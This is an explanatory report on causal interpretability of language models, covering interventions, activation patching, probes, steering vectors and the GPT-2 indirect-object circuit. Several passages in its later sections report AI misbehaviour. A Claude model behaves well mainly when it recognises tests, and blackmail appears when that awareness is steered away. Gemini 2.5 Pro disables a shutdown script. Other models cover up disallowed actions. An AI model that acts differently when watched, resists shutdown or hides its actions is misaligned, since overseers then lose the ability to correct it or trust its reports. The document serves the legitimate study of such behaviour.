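# Causal interpretability of language models

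## Language models as systems of causes

Causal interpretability is the attempt to explain a language model's behavior by its causes. These may be features of the prompt, states inside the network, or reasoning steps that the model writes out before its answer. A typical question is why a chat assistant refuses some requests and complies with others. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give two possible answers. The model may have relied on an internal concept of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Both kinds of model can behave identically on the prompts that someone happened to test, but the one that relies on the concept is much more likely to behave sensibly on new prompts.

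### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), GPT-2 gave about 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he" after the prompt "The nurse said that".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it in two steps:

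$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this recursion in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, showing that the stream at any layer is the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. This additive form is convenient for causal work because a researcher can remove one component's output and let the later layers recompute from the rest.

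The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. For each position, a head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from the positions it can draw on and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the stream. The feed-forward step, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. One matrix maps the vector to a longer one, a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. Heads route information and MLPs transform it or retrieve facts, though the division is not strict.

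After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The draw is the only random step, because the network computes the probabilities deterministically. In this report, an "activation" is any vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position.

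### A complete causal graph that explains very little

Scientists who study causes usually have to infer how the parts of their system are connected, but the connections in a neural network are fully known. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as the complete causal graph from input to output, with every component between them as a node. Researchers can also read and overwrite any activation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables exactly.

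A second advantage is that an experimenter can make any change to a network, run the same prompt with and without it, and compare the outputs. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. Statisticians call this limit the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Vig and colleagues point out that it does not arise for a network.

However, the complete graph is nearly useless as an explanation. A list of the billions of multiplications behind one token fully accounts for that token but doesn't help a reader understand it. The Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox, because someone can follow every operation and still be unable to say whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) identify the difficulty as finding high-level regularities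 that leave out irrelevant detail. Simple explanations of a network are easy to invent, so the researcher's task is to show that a given explanation is true of the computation.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The standard language for such claims is the structural causal model. In the textbook form given by *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), each variable of interest has an equation

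$$V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j)$$

where $PA_j$ are its parents, the variables that feed directly into it, and $U_j$ is an exogenous variable, which stands for whatever comes from outside the model. A transformer fits this form easily. The variables are activations, their parents are earlier activations, and the functions are the arithmetic of the layers. From outside come the prompt and the randomness of the draw.

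An intervention, written $do(h := h')$, replaces the equation for $h$ with the constant $h'$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. It forces the value while keeping the prompt the same. This differs from observing that $h$ equals $h'$, which means collecting the runs in which $h$ happened to take that value, because the prompts in those runs may have much else in common. In activation patching, the most common intervention experiment, the forced value comes from a run on another prompt.

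A counterfactual describes what the output of a particular observed run would have been if $h$ had been $h'$. Computing it takes three steps: inferring the exogenous values behind the run (abduction), intervening to set $h$ to $h'$ (action), and recomputing the output with those exogenous values held fixed (prediction).

For generated text, holding them fixed includes fixing the randomness of the draw. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write the draw as a deterministic rule that adds independent random noise $U_i$ to each logit $z_i$ and takes the token with the largest $z_i + U_i$. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the rule reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. One can then infer noise consistent with an observed text, change the network, and generate the text that the changed network produces with the same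 noise. When they did this with GPT2-XL and a Llama 3 model, interventions aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

The choice of rule matters because different rules can produce the same results in every experiment but imply different counterfactuals. Suppose a reply opens with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability one half, whether or not a researcher intervenes on some activation. A random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines which word is printed. One program prints "Sorry" whenever $u$ is below one half. Another does the same in ordinary runs but, under the intervention, prints "Sorry" when $u$ is one half or more. Both programs print "Sorry" half the time with or without the intervention, so comparing these rates cannot distinguish them. But with $u$ held fixed, the intervention would have changed every reply in the second program and none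 in the first.

### Three rungs, and a model that refuses

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. An answer at one level also settles the corresponding questions at lower levels, but not those at higher levels. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined for almost all structural causal models.

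*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies the ladder to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Let $h$ be an activation at some layer and $y$ be whether the model refused.

**Association** means that $h$ carries information about refusal, so that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict $y$ from $h$. If the probe does well, they can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could shape both $h$ and the refusal. Harmfulness is a likely candidate, since the requests that a model refuses are mostly harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the two concepts correspond to distinct directions among the activations (a direction is a fixed vector that one can add or remove). Pushing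 activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests could therefore be detecting either harmfulness or refusal.

**Intervention** compares $p(y \mid do(h := h'))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that setting $h$ in this way changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that $h$ is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found several geometrically distinct directions that all raise refusal in much the same way, so finding one that works is little evidence that it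 is the only one.

**Counterfactuals** concern a single case. Suppose a jailbreak worked on prompt $x_0$. A counterfactual question asks which value $h'$, in place of $h$, would have made the model refuse, so that $y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)$ is a refusal. The answer holds for that run and extends to other prompts only with further assumptions about how the model works.

Experiments on networks seem able to reach the counterfactual level of the causal ladder, at least for claims about the network's own arithmetic. Vig and colleagues observe that one can rerun the same input under any intervention. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model supports counterfactuals, and an experimenter who records the prompt and the noise has everything that abduction would have to recover. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that counterfactual claims remain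 largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and that ordinary activation patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

The caution matters when the claim is about something other than raw activations. "It would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful" mentions a variable, recognition of harm, for which nobody has an equation. Someone has to decide which values of $h$ count as recognition, because the experiment alone doesn't determine this.

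### What there is to explain

The question "Why did the model refuse?" can be about one reply to one prompt or about a behaviour across many prompts, such as the model's tendency to refuse requests for weapons advice. Barez and colleagues describe a matching split in the study of circuits, the subgraphs of a network that carry out a particular computation. Query-level work traces how internal features combine to produce the decision on one input. Capability-level work defines a behaviour by a set of prompts and looks for a small group of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. Findings at one level do not necessarily carry over to the other. For example, an intervention that causes refusal on half the prompts and prevents it on the other half may have an average effect of zero, even though it strongly affects every reply.

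Researchers also study which training examples produced a behaviour (training-data attribution) and when in training it appeared (learning dynamics), using methods of their own. Causal interpretability, as this report uses the term, concerns individual outputs and behaviours across prompts in a model that has finished training.

### A short history

When Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation training algorithm in 1986, they also inspected the weights and activations of their small neural networks to see what rules the networks had learned. Mueller and colleagues regard this as arguably the first study of its kind. Through the 1990s researchers extracted rules and decision trees from networks, until the networks grew too large for the results to be readable. The methods that replaced this extraction were mostly correlational: visualisations, maps of influential inputs and,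 especially from 2017 to 2019, probes. Critics objected that a probe can find information the network never uses. Around 2018 some groups began to change activations instead of only reading them. Giulianelli and colleagues, for instance, used a probe's gradients to alter a language model's internal states.

The 2020 study of GPT-2 by Vig and colleagues made the approach widely popular. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, variables through which a cause has its effect, and asked which of them carried gender bias from a word such as "nurse" to the choice between "he" and "she". A relatively small number of components carried much of the effect. A year later, Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network and a simpler algorithm respond the same way to matching interventions. They tested it on a hard set of logical inferences between sentences.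 A network based on Google's language model BERT got 88% of them right, and its internal states partly behaved like the variables of a logical procedure. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

Work on circuits in language models followed in 2022 and 2023. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. These auxiliary networks break activations into a large number of features that are easier to read. An autoencoder learns its features from correlations, without any intervention, so researchers must test separately whether those features cause anything. Most current methods for finding circuits explain a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over a long reply is still hard to trace.

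Papers in the field also word some claims more strongly than their experiments support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as claims on a higher rung of the causal ladder than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs.

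## What makes an explanation of behaviour causal

Suppose a chat assistant refuses to state the lethal dose of a common painkiller. The word "lethal" in the request can explain the refusal if the model would have answered without that word. Someone might instead point out that the model predicts the next token, which may be true but cannot explain why it refused here, because the model also predicts the next token when it complies. Philosophers of science have developed two accounts of what a causal explanation must contain, and interpretability researchers draw on both.

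### Interventions and mechanisms

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward set out the interventionist account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would differ if its causes differed. Millière and Buckner apply this account to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They call $X$ a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. The relation runs one way. For example, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

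A causal explanation of behaviour needs a variable that could have had another value and a prediction of what the model would then do. One can test the role of the word "lethal" in a prompt by replacing it with "usual" and running the prompt again, without knowing how the network works inside. The experimenter has to make sure that the change affects the output only through the variable being tested. Rewriting a request may also make it shorter or friendlier, and a vector forced into the network may be unlike anything the network computes on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that the effect fit the hypothesis and not be explainable as a mere disturbance.

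In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver also require a mechanistic explanation to name the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. For the refusal, it might describe attention heads that carry information about "lethal" to the last token position, MLP neurons there that respond to that information, and the effect of those neurons on the logit of "Sorry". A list of important heads would be insufficient because it leaves out what the heads do and how they connect. A complete list of the network's multiplications would also be insufficient. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it a "re-description fallacy" to treat such a restatement as an answer to questions about mechanisms.

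The two accounts fit together, since researchers test a proposed mechanism by intervening on its parts. However, one successful intervention is far from enough to establish a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe a common mistake, in which a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change and reports having found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that setting those components in this way is enough to shift the output, on average over the tested prompts. It doesn't show whether the model needs them, because other components might produce the same behaviour by another route.

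### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe can recover a concept from activations even if nothing later in the network depends on that concept. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word.

A small made-up case shows how this can happen in a network. Let an activation have two entries, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. The entry $h_1$ records whether a request is harmful, $h_2$ records whether it is in French, and the later layers compute refusal from $h_1$ alone. A probe can then read the language from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, yet changing that entry has no effect on refusal:

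$$p(y \mid do(h_2 := h_2')) = p(y)$$

A probe for harm might also rely on $h_2$ if every harmful request in its training data happened to be in French. It would then score well on similar data but fail on harmful requests in English.

Other ways of reading a network have the same limitation. A large attention weight on a word need not mean that the word matters. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers have switched off many attention heads in trained models with little effect on performance. For sparse autoencoders, researchers often have a language model describe a feature in words, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. This tests what occurs together with the feature, but not the feature's effects. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that such scores could be high even for transformers with random weights,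 which had learned nothing.

### Control without representation

A steering vector is a fixed vector $v$ that a researcher adds to an activation $h$, with some strength $\alpha$, to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. If the refusal rate changes with $\alpha$ under $do(h := h + \alpha v)$, the vector gives control over refusal. Researchers often go further and say that the model "represents" refusal, or honesty, along such a direction. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the claim that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable that the model's own computation passes through.

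Being able to control a behaviour is not enough to explain it, as an extreme case shows. The logit of "Sorry" is $z = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state after the last layer and $w$ is the token's row in the final matrix. Ignoring the rescaling step, adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ raises this logit by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the reply will begin with "Sorry" even if the user asked for a soup recipe. This gives nearly perfect control, but $w$ may have nothing to do with how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering vectors usually act in earlier layers, where it is harder to see what they change. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a vector may mix several concepts, or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

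Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and colleagues (2024) as a case where a probe is accurate but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

Millière and Buckner take three conditions for representation from mainstream philosophical theories. An activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the feature. Probes address only the first condition.

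Researchers can test the condition about error, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request to explain how to "kill a process" on a computer. If the activation thought to represent harm is high on this prompt, and lowering it makes the model answer, then the refusal depended on the activation even though the activation misrepresented the request. Joshi and colleagues also look for evidence that a steering vector works on other kinds of prompts, and that its effects combine as expected with the rest of the computation.

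### Counting the overstatements

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 50 papers to count such slips. For each of 186 claims, they recorded which rung the paper's method could establish and which rung the wording asserted. They judged the wording by its verbs, because few papers state exactly what quantity they are estimating. In about half of the claims, the wording could be read as asserting a higher rung than the method could establish. Typical cases were probe results reported in causal language, patching results reported as "the circuit", and results from one set of prompts stated as general facts.

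The audit treats "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. Putting the word on the lowest rung would remove every gap that depends on it. The treatment of "the circuit" is also questionable, because whether a circuit is the only one is a matter of uniqueness, which Joshi and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from which rung a claim is on.

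The annotation also has problems. The primary annotator's confidence averaged 4.9 for claims without a gap and 4.0 for claims with a gap of two rungs, so the annotator was least sure about the most serious cases. Annotators' confidence ratings agreed at close to chance level, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues say the pattern may reflect "model-specific calibration", which suggests that language models did at least some of the annotating. The audit is decent evidence that ambiguous wording is common in the field, but I would not put much weight on the figure of one half.

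### Counterfactuals about vectors and about concepts

The audit placed activation patching on the middle rung, consistent with Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But if replacing one activation while rerunning a prompt answers a counterfactual question, the audit understated the evidence in some of the papers it covered.

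For claims about vectors, it does answer one, as long as the experimenter keeps the prompt and the noise behind the draw fixed. This holds even for the formula that Joshi and colleagues give for the necessity of a set of components $S$ on a prompt $x_0$:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

Anyone with access to the network can set these components to zero, run $x_0$ and compare the outputs. Joshi and colleagues object that the claim requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed. This is a fair demand, but an experimenter can meet it by stating what they chose. They can remove a component by setting it to zero or to its average, and the two may give different results. Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, so it also matters whether the experimenter lets them respond or freezes them at their original values. Running the network can settle whether the component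 is necessary under each version of the test, but not which version someone had in mind when they called it "necessary".

Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done had it recognised a request as harmful, are harder to check. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ makes the model refuse a jailbreak prompt that had worked before. The vector may have made the model treat the request as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse regardless of harm. Both hypotheses predict the same output, so a researcher cannot distinguish them even with an exact rerun. The researcher can test where their predictions differ, for example by asking the model, with $v$ still added, whether the request is harmful. But this test assumes that the model's answer reflects the same recognition of harm that governs its refusals.

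This problem also arises on the interventional rung. "Stronger recognition of harm raises the refusal rate" is an interventional claim about an average, and testing it requires the same assumption about $v$. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious about concepts. Their caution applies to interventional claims as well as counterfactual ones, but not to claims about vectors.

Controlled supervision would be data in which one concept varies separately from others. One example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. However, it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. The guarantee replaces the assumption about where a concept is located with an assumption about the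 data, which may be easier to check.

Part of the disagreement is over what "counterfactual" means. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples and call them "often unverifiable". Such a prediction can be checked for one new prompt by running it, but no finite number of runs can check it for every future jailbreak. Used this way, the word refers to the problem of generalisation, which is also central to a dispute about whether researchers need causal understanding at all.

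### Success on tasks as a substitute for understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published on 1 December 2025, argues that researchers should measure progress by success on well-chosen tasks, and not by how much of a network they have reverse-engineered. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Research should help artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well, and it should pay off within about ten years.
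2. Near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, networks compensate for ablated components, and models now work through long reasoning and many uses of tools.
3. Researchers easily fool themselves about progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring them by reconstruction error and sparsity, and found it unclear what a better score was good for. It learned more by testing whether probes built on autoencoder features held up better on new kinds of data, which for the most part they did not.
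4. Partial understanding can be enough to solve important problems.
5. Researchers should therefore choose a "proxy task", on which success would give real grounds for thinking that they are closer to the final goal. They should try the simplest methods first and judge them by the result.

The main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8%. The team had derived the vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better.

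Critics have disputed several of the premises. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the ten-year horizon, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The Google DeepMind team allows research driven by curiosity if researchers limit the time they spend on it and then test their findings on a task. The team also reports that Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

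The pessimism about reverse engineering may also be out of date. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models can be understood without an autoencoder. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of units had one main job, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if they hold, a mechanistic explanation must describe how the parts are organised as well as what each neuron does.

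The pragmatic position still allows for causal explanation. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took precedence over everything else. The model then always complied. This is a causal explanation by Woodward's standard, because it shows what change in the prompt would have changed the behaviour. It would not satisfy Machamer, Darden and Craver, because it does not describe the model's parts or how they are organised.

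Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task need not generalise. It supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would also solve the proxy task but fail on the real goal. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that revert when the question is paraphrased, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Google DeepMind's team accepts this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for cases where a method succeeds on the proxy but fails on the goal, including by testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance the assumptions under which a result should generalise. This would be more informative where it works, but they acknowledge that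 nobody has yet validated their framework by using it to predict failures.

The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is evidence about the model's alignment if the vector made the model stop believing that it was being tested. If the vector also disturbed something else, part of the 8% may be a side effect. The Google DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty and reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The vectors had the same effect on what the model said about testing, so they must have differed in something else. To interpret the 8%, researchers need to know what the vector changed, and showing that it controls behaviour is not enough to establish this.

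### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions.

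These investigations still need causal explanations. Lindsey writes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its context drove the decision. Investigators can examine the contextual factors by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. The question about thinking concerns a concept in a single case, so answering it requires an assumption about which activations represent that concept.

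Anthropic already has a tool aimed at such questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also turned up cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

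The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it reports. Accurately rebuilding an activation from its description shows that the description carries information about the activation, but, as with a successful probe, it doesn't show whether the model used that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including varying the prompt.

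## Finding causes inside the network

To find out whether a model uses an activation, researchers change the activation and rerun the model. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task, called indirect object identification, because a simple algorithm can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other.

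### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be the prompt above and $x'$ the same prompt with the two names exchanged, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Let $M$ be a component, such as one attention head, and $M(x)$ its output on $x$. Write $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" when the model runs on $x$ but the component has the output it would have had on $x'$. Changing the prompt from $x'$ to $x$ then has these effects:

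$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x', M(x')) \\
\text{indirect} &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x')) \\
\text{direct} &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x', M(x'))
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect is the change in output when only the component receives its value from $x$. The direct effect is the change in output when everything except the component receives its value from $x$.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on $x$ and −3.0 on $x'$, so the total effect is 6.0. A researcher saves one head's output on $x$ and inserts it into the run on $x'$, and the logit difference becomes 1.5. The model now gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", even though "John" is the correct answer for $x'$. The indirect effect is 1.5 − (−3.0) = 4.5, so this head restores 4.5/6.0 = 75% of the total effect.

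It would be a mistake to conclude that the rest of the network accounts for the other 25%. Suppose that inserting the head's $x'$ output into the run on $x$ lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.0. The direct effect is then 2.0 − (−3.0) = 5.0, or 83% of the total, and the two percentages add up to far more than 100. The discrepancy is an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{total} - \text{direct} - \text{indirect} = 6.0 - 5.0 - 4.5 = -3.5$$

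In this example, restoring the head gains 4.5 but removing it loses only 1.0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two measurements is always the interaction term. Restoring a component measures the indirect effect as defined above, and removing it measures the indirect effect plus the interaction. Papers differ on which of these they call the "natural indirect effect". Pearl (2001) used the name for the effect measured by restoring, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention that uses it for the effect measured by removing.

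### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher runs a prompt, then runs it again with one component's output replaced by something uninformative, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the two outputs. Choosing the replacement is difficult. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over a set of reference prompts.

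Replacing a component's output with an average removes only the information that varies among the reference prompts. If these were all like the sentence about Mary and John, the average would still carry the information that one of the names occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Another option is resample ablation, which inserts the component's output from some other prompt. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompt, so researchers average the results over several prompts.

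Activation patching uses a matched pair of prompts, as in the example with 75%. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on $x$ and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on $x'$ and record the output.
3. Run it on $x'$ again with the saved activation in place, and see how far the output moves towards the output on $x$.

Papers call this version denoising. Exchanging the roles of the two prompts gives noising, which removes the component's information from the run on $x$.

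The pair of prompts determines which components an experiment can detect. In both prompts of the example, the repeated name is the second of the two. A head that encodes only the position of the repetition therefore has nearly the same output on both, and patching it changes almost nothing. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the original prompt with one containing three unrelated names, a head that helps detect the repetition ranked second of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. When they exchanged the names instead, the head fell out of the top 26.

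Activation patching shows that a head matters but not which later components it acts through. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the route from a sender to a receiver. The researcher runs the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt, while holding all other attention heads at their original outputs. This gives the input the receiver would get if only the sender had changed. The researcher then runs the original prompt again with that input at the receiver, lets everything after it recompute, and measures the logit difference.

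There are many more routes than components, so testing them one at a time is slow. An automated method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection and deleting it if the effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{x} - h_{ij}^{x'}\right)$$

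Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation that component $i$ passes to component $j$. Barez and colleagues note that this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. But a straight-line approximation can miss interactions.

### Why removing and restoring can disagree

Two heads might both signal "Mary" on $x$ and send no signal on $x'$. If later layers combine the signals through an OR gate, either one is enough to produce "Mary", whereas an AND gate requires both.

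| Gate | Both heads signal | One head removed | Neither head signals | One head restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Mary | Mary | John | Mary |
| AND | Mary | John | John | John |

With the OR gate, removing one head from the run on $x$ changes nothing, so the head looks irrelevant, but restoring the same head in the run on $x'$ brings back the whole effect, so it looks decisive. With the AND gate, removing one head destroys the behaviour, but restoring one has no effect. Both experiments are correct in each case, because removal tests whether the head is necessary when the other head is active, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient when the other head is inactive.

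If "Mary" counts as 1 and "John" as 0, the interaction is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate. Real components give intermediate values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, and that its maximum size shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. They then ranked the attention heads of several models, once by removal and once by restoration. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). For indirect objects in GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was only 0.15. A list of "the most important heads" can therefore depend mostly on whether researchers patched to remove or to restore.

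### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used these methods to look for all the parts of GPT-2 small needed to name Mary. Their study was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

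The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching to the logits to find three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10. From the last position of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

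The next question was why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching to their query vectors identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer them away from the repeated name. These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition, and they mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. Two other heads consistently lower the score of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

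Wang and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- Faithfulness: with everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference should stay close to the full model's. It came within 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full score.
- Completeness: the circuit and the full model should remain similar when the same heads are missing from both. For random sets of heads, and for whole classes, they did. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score.
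- Minimality: every head should matter in some setting. Each one changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, without the heads that oppose the answer or any backup heads, was even closer to the full model on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1, but it failed the completeness test much more easily. High faithfulness therefore did not show that the researchers had found all the parts the model uses.

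The circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 answer incorrectly. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should lead it to the wrong name. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". This is good evidence that repetition matters, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

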